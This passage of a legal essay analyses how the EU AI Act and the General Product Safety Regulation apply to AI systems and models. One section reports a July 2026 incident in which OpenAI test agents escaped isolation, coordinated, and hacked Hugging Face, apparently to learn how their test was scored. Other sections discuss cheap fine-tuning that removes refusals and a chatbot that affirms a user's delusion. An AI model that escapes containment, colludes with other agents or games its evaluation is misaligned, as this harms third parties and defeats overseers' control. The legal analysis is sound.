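But they do not have to wait for its approval. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, Gauci contrasts this with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, under which an organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead if a high risk remains after all the planned safeguards. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, concludes that the AI Act is mostly risk management in the language of rights. That seems a fair description of the high-risk rules, though not of the prohibitions in Article 5.

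Other lawyers are more hopeful about the combination. *The EU AI Act and the challenge of protecting fundamental rights* proposes that the Act may create a new "human rights risk-based approach" that joins the two traditions. Such an approach needs a workable method, and in 2024 Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* called the lack of one the "elephant in the room".

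Mantelero's 2026 note, which advises EU-funded researchers and is not official guidance, describes a method for assessing harms to rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. They do not use numerical scores or average the results across rights, so a welfare program cannot offset a serious loss of privacy by greatly improving access to benefits. This answers part of the objection about measurement, since the method doesn't require all rights to share one scale, but someone must still decide how severe a harm has to be to be unacceptable.

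### The case for one procedure

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants may need both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. If it did them separately, it would describe the same system and applicants twice and cover many of the same risks. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines both in one 64-page document, where the organisation describes its system once and then checks whether each assessment is required.

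There is also a case for assessing safety and rights together. Mantelero gives the example of AI for personalised medicine that under-represents some groups of patients. The same defect can damage their health and discriminate against them. If separate teams check clinical safety and equal treatment, each may see only one of these harms, or fix it in a way that makes the other worse.

Harms assessed through the same procedure should still be judged by separate standards. The bank would still have to consult the data protection regulator if a high privacy risk remained, even though Article 27 only requires it to notify the market surveillance authority. A patient's right to equal treatment also needs to be assessed separately, however accurate the system is on average.

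### A companion chatbot that deepens a delusion

Suppose a user of a companion app comes to believe that the neighbours are spying on them. The chatbot repeatedly agrees, and the user ends up in hospital. This is harm to health under both of the Commission's documents, and the Commission counts chatbots as products under the General Product Safety Regulation. The company cannot easily defend itself by saying that the user was already vulnerable, because it has to consider who is likely to use the product, and lonely people are obvious customers for a companion app.

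The risk is hard to estimate because some users would have become ill anyway, so the company needs to know how much risk the chatbot adds. Suppose it adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a hospital stay over the product's lifetime. On the Safety Gate grid, that harm would normally be level 3 and the risk would be rated medium. With 10 million users, about 500 more people would still end up in hospital.

The AI Act adds only limited requirements for companion apps. An ordinary companion app is usually not high-risk, so Article 9 does not apply to it, although the Act prohibits some harmful forms of manipulation. The provider must also make sure that users know they are talking to an AI system, but someone can know this and still believe what it tells them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions in November 2026 as a possible topic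 for its work.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a program to shortlist job applicants, and it selects 500 of 1,000 men but only 400 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The women lose income and a fair chance at a job, but these losses would not count as endangerment under the draft guidelines. The General Product Safety Regulation does not cover them either, because the program is not a consumer product.

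The AI Act covers this harm, because employment is on its high-risk list and discrimination is a risk to a fundamental right. From December 2027 the provider must look for the bias and reduce it. Suppose the provider cuts the number of women affected from 100 to 10 and judges the remaining risk acceptable. A product safety authority might regard that as a good result, but one of the ten women might still have a claim under discrimination law, and the provider's risk assessment would not settle that claim.

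The fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 would often not apply here. A public hospital that used the tool would have to carry one out, but a private supermarket chain generally would not. This seriously weakens the argument that Article 27 makes up for the shortcomings of the product safety approach, because bias in private hiring is one of the most familiar examples of AI discrimination.

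### A model that erodes trust in information

Suppose people use a language model to fill hundreds of websites with false local news. Few of the articles do much damage, but after several years many readers no longer believe genuine reports either. This loss of trust is not an injury or an illness, and it is hard to name a particular victim.

The AI Act's stated aims extend this far. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats democracy and the rule of law as part of the fundamental rights that the Act protects. The Act's high-risk duties are much narrower. They cover systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a general writing tool does not become high-risk just because some customers use it to produce false news. An assessor would also struggle to write a harm scenario for such a tool, because the damage comes from millions of outputs by many models and has other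 causes, such as the decline of local newspapers.

The Act deals with part of the problem through transparency. As Kaminski and Selbst describe, providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public concern. These duties help readers when publishers are honest, but the owner of a fake news site has little reason to comply. The separate duties on systemic risk for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant to harm on this scale, and they do not use conformity assessment or CE marking.

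## When software or an AI model is a product on the market

Most product safety duties apply only if there is a product and a company has placed it on the market. A toaster meets both conditions when its manufacturer first supplies it to a shop. A prototype that stays in the manufacturer's laboratory has not been placed on the market, however dangerous it is. Both conditions are harder to apply to AI, because a chatbot is not a physical object and a developer may use a powerful model for months before any customer does.

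### Whether software is a product

The General Product Safety Regulation defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that someone supplies or makes available, even for free or as part of a service. The item must be intended for consumers, or be one that consumers are likely to use anyway under reasonably foreseeable conditions. Accounting software for large companies is therefore outside the Regulation, but could be covered if households start to use it.

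The definition does not mention software. During negotiations, some lawmakers wanted it to cover software that has no connection to a physical product. Project DISCO's *No, standalone software isn't a "product"*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, opposed the idea. It argued that an app is very unlikely to injure anyone or damage property, and that the duties, such as following packaging rules and giving products a batch number, were written for tangible things.

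The argument about harm is weaker than it once was, since a chatbot that deepens a user's delusion can put that person in hospital. The argument about fit is stronger, though some of the duties adapt easily. Article 9(5), for example, accepts a batch number "or other element" that identifies the product, so a version number could be enough. Labels are harder to adapt because, according to *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software* (2025), a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission does not let manufacturers rely on digital labels alone. The details must be on the product or, failing that, on its packaging or in an accompanying document. An app has no packaging, and a page inside the app is the obvious equivalent, but lawmakers did not write the rule with that in mind.

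Mason Hayes & Curran report that most lawyers long thought the Regulation covered software only as part of a physical product. On 27 November 2024, the Commission published answers to common questions in which it treated standalone software as covered. A few days later, Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *AI sector has another EU law to think about* that the position of standalone software and AI was still unclear and might take years of disputes to settle.

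The European Commission gave its fullest answer in its November 2025 guidelines, where it interprets "any item" to include intangible things and lists apps and software, "including for example chatbots". Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, but the text gives the Commission some support. Article 6 requires assessors to consider "non-embedded items" that change how a product works, which fits an app that controls an oven. The argument against the Commission's reading is that lawmakers can mention software explicitly when they want to cover it, as they did in the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

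A company might also argue that a chatbot on a website is a service, and the Regulation does not cover services. It does cover products that consumers use in the course of a service, and the Commission's examples include rented bicycles and gym machines. A chatbot resembles a gym machine because the customer operates it. A human counsellor who uses a language model to draft advice is a harder case because the client does not operate the model. The Commission does count tattoo ink as a covered product, although the customer does not handle it either, but ink acts directly on the customer's body, while the counsellor can reject the model's draft.

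### Models and systems

Most of this argument does not arise under the AI Act, which applies to "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" whether or not software counts as a product. A model is the part that developers train, and on its own it is little more than a very large file of numbers called weights. It becomes part of a system when someone adds what it needs to receive inputs and act on them, such as a chat window or access to a company's database. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. The Act does not define AI agents. Nannini and colleagues class them as systems because agents have tools and can change things outside themselves, for instance by sending an email or moving money.

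The AI Act sets duties for a model itself only if the model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times that much computation, because it can do just one kind of task. If a hospital uses that model to record consultations, any duties under the Act concern the system that includes the model.

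The General Product Safety Regulation still matters when the AI Act applies, because Article 2(9) of the AI Act preserves other product safety law. The AI Act's disclosure rule sets no general health requirements for a companion chatbot, so the General Product Safety Regulation covers the risk to users' mental health. It adds much less for a high-risk system, because Article 9 of the AI Act already covers risks to health and safety.

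However, Article 2(1) of the Regulation exempts manufacturers from a whole block of duties, including the written risk analysis, where EU product law sets "specific requirements" for a product. The AI Act probably counts as such a law. The maker of a companion app could then argue that the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI system is a specific requirement, even though it has little to do with health. If that argument succeeded, the company could still sell only safe products, because that duty applies to any risk the other law does not cover. But it would not have to record before the sale why it thinks the product is safe. A court might well refuse to let a disclosure rule have that effect, and the Commission's statement that the Regulation covers low-risk AI would support that refusal.

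### Placing on the market and putting into service

Placing a product on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. A company makes a product available by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, an online offer counts as making the product available if the company aims it at consumers in the EU. An American app with a Polish version and prices in euros would probably meet that test.

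For ordinary products, the European Commission applies this test to each unit. A toaster that leaves the factory today must meet today's rules, even if the manufacturer has sold the same design for ten years. Software has no obvious unit. Each download might count as one, but users of a hosted chatbot never receive a copy.

The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as a whole, so its provider places it on the market only once, when it first offers the model in the EU in any form. This can be a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app, or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. If a developer supplies its model only to an American company, which then sells an app built on it in the EU, the model still counts as placed on the EU market when the app goes on sale there. The developer is the model's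 provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the app company is the provider.

AI systems can also come under the Act without a sale. "Putting into service" covers the first supply of a system to a deployer and supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a credit-scoring program for its own branches is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, even if no other company ever obtains it. The definition of "putting into service" covers only systems, while Article 2(1) covers providers of general-purpose models when they place those models on the market. This difference causes most of the difficulty in applying the Act to models used only inside the company that developed them.

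### Research and internal use

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A lift company can likewise drop-test a prototype in a test shaft without first asking a notified body. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

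It is harder to tell when testing ends and use begins for an AI model than for a lift in a factory, because AI developers often have their own staff use a model for work before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Staff may use such a model for contracts and recruitment, or to help build the next model.

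Recital 97 of the AI Act says that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. But the duties for models do not apply if the provider uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists internal use as an example of placing on the market if the process is essential to a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

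A model that only summarises a developer's internal meetings would normally stay outside the rules. If the developer used the same model to screen job applicants in Paris, it would affect the applicants' rights, so it would count as placed on the market. It would also count if it checked every customer's request to a paid chatbot that could not run without it.

The disputed case is a model that helps to build its successor. The developer can call this work research, but a regulator could reply that the successor is a product and that the work is essential to providing it.

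Pistillo argues that the Act covers much internal use. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, so in practice the developer has to build it into a system. When staff in the EU start to use that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use, and under Recital 97 the model inside counts as placed on the market. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before internal deployment. The exclusion for scientific research would still apply, but only if research were the system's sole purpose.

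This reading gives effect to the words "own use", which would otherwise add little. But it relies on a recital to bring in models, and recitals cannot extend the articles. Article 3(63) also excludes models from the definition of a general-purpose model when they are used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo considers a broader argument, that any use in a company's own business is "placing on the market", but accepts that this would leave little difference between that term and "putting into service". The case for covering internal use looks good for recruitment and customer support, but weaker for AI research, the internal use that worries safety researchers most.

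Some duties can start before release even if this argument fails. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and expects providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from then on. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for those duties, which can be before training has finished. It is less clear how the Commission could enforce the risk duties against a developer that says it may never release the model.

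### Updates and learning after release

A chatbot may change every week after it is sold. Product safety law handles such changes through the concept of substantial modification. Under Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or a higher risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. Mason Hayes & Curran give software updates as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. Unlike a new colour scheme, an update that gives a companion app a memory of past conversations could qualify as substantial, because it may strengthen a user's attachment or a delusion.

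The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and puts the system's compliance in doubt, or a change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. For example, if the provider of a hiring tool has specified in advance and documented how the tool may change, changes within those limits are not substantial modifications.

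This exception suits a tool that adjusts a few weights in its scoring formula. It suits an AI agent less well, because the agent may develop new ways of working from its memory and the results of earlier actions, even if nobody changes the program. It is then hard to say when a modification took place. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace how its behaviour drifts. This result is severe, but it follows from the structure of the Act, because a provider cannot show that a change stayed within the limits it set if it cannot detect the change.

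The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

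If the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, a company that adapts it becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that amount, or 2 × 10^24 operations. Someone who trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests might need only 10^20, which is one 60,000th of the original. That change could affect safety more than a large amount of additional training in Finnish grammar. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the person who removed the safeguards as a provider because the systemic risk had changed. But a company that relies on the figure would have little reason to expect that. The Commission says that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and that it may change its approach.

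### Withdrawal and recall

When a product is dangerous, the law offers two main remedies. Withdrawal stops products in the supply chain from reaching customers, and recall covers products that customers already have. The General Product Safety Regulation defines recall as any measure aimed at the "return" of a product from consumers. The AI Act's definition, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, also includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system.

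The AI Act's broader definition of recall suits hosted AI. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can disable it for everyone or restore an earlier version within minutes, whereas a toaster manufacturer has to find its customers first, and many never respond. But the definition covers only systems made available to deployers, and someone who uses a companion app at home is not a deployer. For that user the older definition applies, which is about returning the product, and a hosted app gives the user nothing to return. This may matter little in practice, because the company supplies the chatbot anew each time a user opens it, so an order to stop supplying it has the effect of a recall.

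Switching off a chatbot can also cause harm. A hospital may have built its appointment system on the model, and some users of a companion app may be distressed to lose it overnight. An authority would have to compare these risks with the danger that led to the recall, as it would when recalling a faulty pacemaker. A corrected version is usually better, and a provider that hosts the model can deliver it to everyone at once. The Regulation also entitles consumers to remedies such as a repair, a replacement or a refund, but people who used the chatbot for free have no payment to get back.

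Downloadable weights are much harder to remove from use. The provider can delete its own files and ask websites to remove theirs, which works as a withdrawal. But it cannot disable copies on other people's computers, and anyone who has a copy can make more, unlike the owner of a recalled toaster. Both legal definitions cover measures that aim at a result, so a public request to delete the files could count as a recall even if hardly anyone complied.

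The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For a hosted model, the definitions for systems can serve as a guide. For weights that thousands of people have downloaded, an order could require little more than warnings and an end to further distribution. Anything that could make such a model unacceptably dangerous has to be found before release, because a recall would not retrieve the downloaded copies.

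The AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, but the European Commission notes that this exemption does not cover models that present systemic risk.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

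In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had three investigators at OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and some of them identified the attack as outside their task. The totals are estimates because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

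OpenAI had not supplied these agents to anyone, and the victim was a company that had no part in the test. Product safety law is poorly suited to such a case because it was mostly written for products that reach outsiders through a sale.

The General Product Safety Regulation did not apply to the test, because no consumer received or used the agents. But if OpenAI sells consumers a product based on one of the models involved, the incident is evidence about that product. The regulation would then require OpenAI to consider whether the product could behave similarly on a customer's computer, and to act if it had reason to believe the product was dangerous.

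The AI Act's high-risk rules did not apply either, because they had not yet taken effect and a hacking test is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. Even after 2027, the duty to report serious incidents under those rules will apply only to high-risk systems on the EU market.

The rules for general-purpose models are the difficult part. METR found that several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. The exclusion in Article 2(8) seems to cover any model that OpenAI had neither released nor put to work, since this was testing before placement on the market. The exception to this exclusion for real-world testing probably does not apply. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep its test contained. A regulator could reply that an environment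 from which agents can reach another company's servers is not a simulation. It would still have to show that the attack was part of a trial for the system's intended purpose.

The case for the exclusion would be weaker if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the internal model in their daily work. On Pistillo's reading, the company would then have put a system into service, and the model inside it would count as placed on the market. On the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, the internal model could also count as already placed on the market if it came from the same main training run as a model on sale in the EU. The two would legally be the same model, so testing the internal one would not be testing "prior to" placement.

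If a model was on the EU market in July and powerful enough to count as presenting systemic risk, its provider's duties continued during internal tests. The provider had to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model's cybersecurity and report serious incidents. These duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. The Commission could use its new powers to examine the safeguards the company has had in place since then, though it is doubtful that it could fine a provider for what happened in July.

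Other laws applied whether or not a model was on the market. Article 2(8) requires excluded research to comply with other EU law, such as the GDPR if the agents reached personal data. Laws against hacking normally require intent, which is hard to establish when a company's agents do something the company tried to prevent. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, such as chemical plants, to plan for accidents that could reach their neighbours, even if the operators have never sold a product. The AI Act contains no comparable duty for a developer whose model never leaves the laboratory.

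## Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

A product's safety depends on how people use it. Suppose a speech recognition program gets 1 word in 50 wrong, or about ten words in a 500-word note. That is good enough for the minutes of a chess club, but if a doctor dictates prescriptions to the same program, one of the wrong words may be a dose. An engineer cannot judge whether the error rate is acceptable without knowing what the program is for.

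Product safety law requires the manufacturer to state a product's intended use, and authorities judge the product against that use and the mistakes people predictably make. This tells engineers what to test, and the manufacturer does not have to answer for every use someone might invent. But a company can influence which rules apply to its product by choosing how to describe it, and the temptation to do so is greatest for AI systems with many possible uses.

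### The legal definitions

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for this is in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk and is then the standard for checking whether it meets the high-risk requirements. If a company sells a tool for marking the French essays of 16-year-olds, it has to show that the tool works for those pupils and essays.

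Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". "Misuse" here does not imply blame, so it includes a teacher misreading a vague menu and having the tool mark poems. The reference to other systems covers cases where no human is careless, such as another company's AI agent sending the tool texts that the tool was never designed to handle.

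The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, has an older account of foreseeable use. Manufacturers must look beyond the use they intend and put themselves in the position of an average user. Authorities check a product in its intended use and in conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But manufacturers can rely on some supervision, so a company that makes a machine tool for trained workers is not responsible when a rental firm hands the tool to untrained consumers.

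The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, in Article 3(13), omits the word "lawful". Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer can generally leave crime out of its risk assessment, but Article 3(13) does not prevent a court from treating a predictable crime as reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Blue Guide cannot override the wording lawmakers chose, though a provider might argue that the older limit still applies.

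### Four kinds of use

| Kind of use | Dining chair | Essay-marking tool for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Someone sits on it at dinner | A teacher marks essays with it and checks the results |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Someone stands on it to change a light bulb | A tired teacher accepts every mark without reading the essays |
| Unforeseeable misuse | Someone bolts it into a homemade aircraft | A museum uses it to guess who wrote an 18th-century letter |
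| Deliberate criminal use | Someone hits a neighbour with it | A fraudster uses its feedback to improve scam letters |

The chair has to bear the weight of a person standing on it, because people stand on chairs, but the manufacturer need not plan for uses that no one could reasonably foresee. Likewise, the provider of the marking tool has to assume that some teachers will stop checking. The provider could, for example, show the mark only after the teacher has scrolled through the essay. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants the guidelines to put more emphasis on automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on AI.

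Misuse that is unforeseeable at first can become foreseeable later. If museums start writing to the company for help with old letters, the company then knows about that use, and Article 9 requires it to keep its risk assessment up to date. Few uses of a general chatbot with millions of users are unforeseeable, because people try almost everything and post the results online.

Criminal use can be foreseeable too. Some people will predictably use chairs as weapons, but product safety law leaves such attacks to the police, partly because no manufacturer can make a chair that nobody could hit people with. That reason is weaker for AI that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can train the system to refuse, watch for patterns of abuse and close a fraudster's account. The AI Act already requires something similar for high-risk systems. Under Article 15, they must resist outsiders'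 attempts to alter their use or outputs by exploiting weaknesses.

The European Commission (2025) took a similar view in its guidelines on the practices that Article 5 prohibits. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), providers are responsible for not releasing a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose, and for adopting safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Foreseeability does not limit the user's responsibility in the same way. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that "use" in these guidelines includes misuse that nobody could have foreseen. A city that turns a harmless system into a social scoring tool in an unforeseeable way can therefore break the law even if the provider has not.

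### Who decides the purpose

The provider writes the description of its system, but it cannot choose the document that suits it best and disregard the others. Suppose the manual for a writing program describes it as a spelling checker, while the brochure for head teachers promises final grades in seconds. The brochure is evidence of the intended purpose, and grading pupils is a high-risk use. The provider makes the initial classification, but market surveillance authorities can disagree with it.

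A product's capabilities do not by themselves determine its intended purpose. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the Court of Justice held that equipment that records brain activity is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It was therefore not enough that a hospital could use the equipment for diagnosis.

A customer can also change the purpose. Suppose the spelling checker is intended only to check spelling, but a school bases final grades on its error counts. Under Article 25(1), anyone who modifies the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The school would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A company also takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

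The original company then ceases to be the provider "of that specific AI system", but it may have to help the new provider. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, it must do so, where relevant, by supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for instance for testing. The company does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

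Article 25 does not specify how much a user has to do to "modify" a purpose. If one teacher glances at the error count before choosing a grade, it would be harsh to treat the school as a manufacturer. A written grading policy based on the count is a much clearer case of modification. CDT Europe has asked the Commission to clarify when deployers become providers, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

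### General-purpose systems in the draft guidelines

A company that sells a chatbot "for any task" has barely specified its intended use. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. These materials include contracts and usage policies as well as advertising. The system's intended purpose is then "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The Commission adds that this applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

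A disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a provider outside the high-risk rules if its examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, a chatbot company cannot rely on a term forbidding exam marking if its advertisement shows a teacher using the chatbot to mark exams. The limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If they are, the provider stays outside the high-risk rules even when some customers ignore the limits.

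The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's page presents the text of 19 May 2026 as a draft for feedback, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

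### Objections to the Commission's reading

BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and keep intended purpose as the test. The Act's definitions give this objection some support, because Article 3(13) treats foreseeable use outside the intended purpose as misuse. The definitions of intended purpose and misuse would merge if foreseeability could turn misuse into intended use. *Brain Products* also supports BSA's position, since the Court looked at what the manufacturer intended, not what buyers could do.

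However, the sentence has to be read with the rest of the draft, under which a foreseeable high-risk use matters only if the provider has also marketed its system for almost any use and has failed to exclude that one consistently. A company that advertises a tool for every office task is advertising it for hiring too. Sales materials are part of the legal definition of intended purpose, so the Commission has a fair basis for holding the company to that claim. Deleting the sentence might not help BSA's members much, because the one before it would still make broadly marketed systems high-risk, without pointing authorities towards the realistic uses.

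The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use, and therefore defines the intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. This describes office use well, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. This reading would also place the heaviest duties on the party that knows least about how the system works.

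The structure of Article 25 is a bigger problem for the Commission. The article covers a customer who turns a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into one that is. Under paragraph 12, a broadly marketed system avoids high-risk status only if its provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, and a provider that has done so will usually owe the customer no help. The duty to help would then hardly ever apply in such cases, although the article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The Commission can reply that recital 85 expects some general-purpose systems to be used as high-risk systems "by themselves", and that the duty still matters for narrower products like the spelling checker.

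A chatbot that paragraph 12 makes high-risk for hiring is probably also high-risk for marking exams and scoring credit, and each use needs its own tests and pass marks. Few companies would attempt this for a general product. Most would exclude the high-risk uses instead, which is easier. The exclusion warns customers, and a company that wants to sell to recruiters still has to accept the duties that go with that market. But paragraph 12 does not require providers to block the excluded uses technically, so they can comply by changing what they write about their systems without changing the systems themselves.

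### The 2026 ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

Lawmakers went further for two kinds of misuse by adding prohibitions in the 2026 amendment. Article 5(1)(ba) covers intimate images, video and audio made without the depicted person's explicit consent, and Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Article 5(1a) limits the ban on selling systems that can produce this material to two situations. In the first, producing it is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into nude images. In the second, the provider does not intend the system to produce it but has not guarded against this predictable misuse.

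The problem is widespread. For the policy brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. These figures include weaker traces, such as search results for pages that no longer exist. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members online, all women, and another 22 members on "gateway" pages, which place links to image-generating tools beside a politician's portrait or biography.

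The ban covers a general image generator only if the generator meets several conditions, each of which addresses a problem that any law on misuse would face.

The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions must make the forbidden output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The foreseeability requirement prevents a provider from relying on its good intentions. The reproducibility requirement seems to protect it from liability for a single result that nobody can obtain again. The Act does not define "reproducible", which makes the test harder to apply to systems whose answers vary. Suppose a filter lets through 1 attempt in 1,000. Someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). A court would probably call that output reproducible, because a user can obtain it just by repeating the attempt enough times.

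The output must be possible without significant technical changes to the system. This condition assigns responsibility sensibly when someone spends weeks retraining a generator on explicit images, because that person has in effect built a different system. The condition is less clear for software that anyone can download. If a user can remove the safety filter by deleting one line of code, the change is technically trivial and the original provider should remain responsible. Retraining that takes an afternoon and a rented computer falls between these cases, and the Act does not specify whether "significant" refers to the effort or the effect.

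The ban applies only if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output. Recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 amendment gives examples, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably either prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a provider cannot defend a poor filter by showing that other providers' filters are equally poor. Providers will prefer the recital's "sufficiently reduce" because it is less strict than the article's "reliably prevent", but the article should prevail where the two conflict.

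The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can trace the person who made 1,000 attempts at misuse and fix the weakness that person exploited. Under Recital 12, providers that have released their systems openly need only take corrective measures that are reasonable given how they distributed the system.

Users of a system, called deployers, break the law only if they use it in order to produce the forbidden material. A photographer who retouches landscapes with a badly protected generator is not liable for its provider's failings, and someone who produces a forbidden image by accident does not break the law either.

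This ban is a better model for legislating on misuse than paragraph 12, because a provider has to change its system if the safeguards are poor, however it markets the system. The ban also leaves the underlying capability lawful. Under recital 12, it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. A safety tester can check most of the conditions before anyone is hurt.

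This approach works partly because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output. A tester can usually recognise a realistic nude image of a known person but cannot tell from the image whether that person consented, so many cautious providers will probably block all such images. Lawmakers could define some other harmful outputs in much the same way, such as a voice generator's imitation of a woman's grandson asking her for money, which is dangerous because it copies a real voice without consent. Computer security is harder because a program that finds weak passwords on a network is the same whether the network's owner or a thief runs it, so a ban would also take the program away from defenders. The approach is also weaker where one successful misuse could kill many people, because correcting misuse after it is reported would be too late.

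Enforcement is the other weak point. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the AI Office will enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Such fines are a serious threat to large developers but are less likely to deter the small, often offshore websites where Shultz and colleagues locate most of the harm. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the rules also cover gateway sites and the misuse of models with downloadable weights. A file of weights is not by itself an AI system, so the ban may apply only to the person who builds it into an app.

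On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting feedback on them until 8 January 2027.

### A general chatbot that people use to assess job applicants

Suppose an employer pastes 200 job applications into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, so from 2 December 2027 someone should have the provider's duties for it. How the chatbot company has described its product largely determines who has those duties.

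| The company's materials | Status of the hiring use | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
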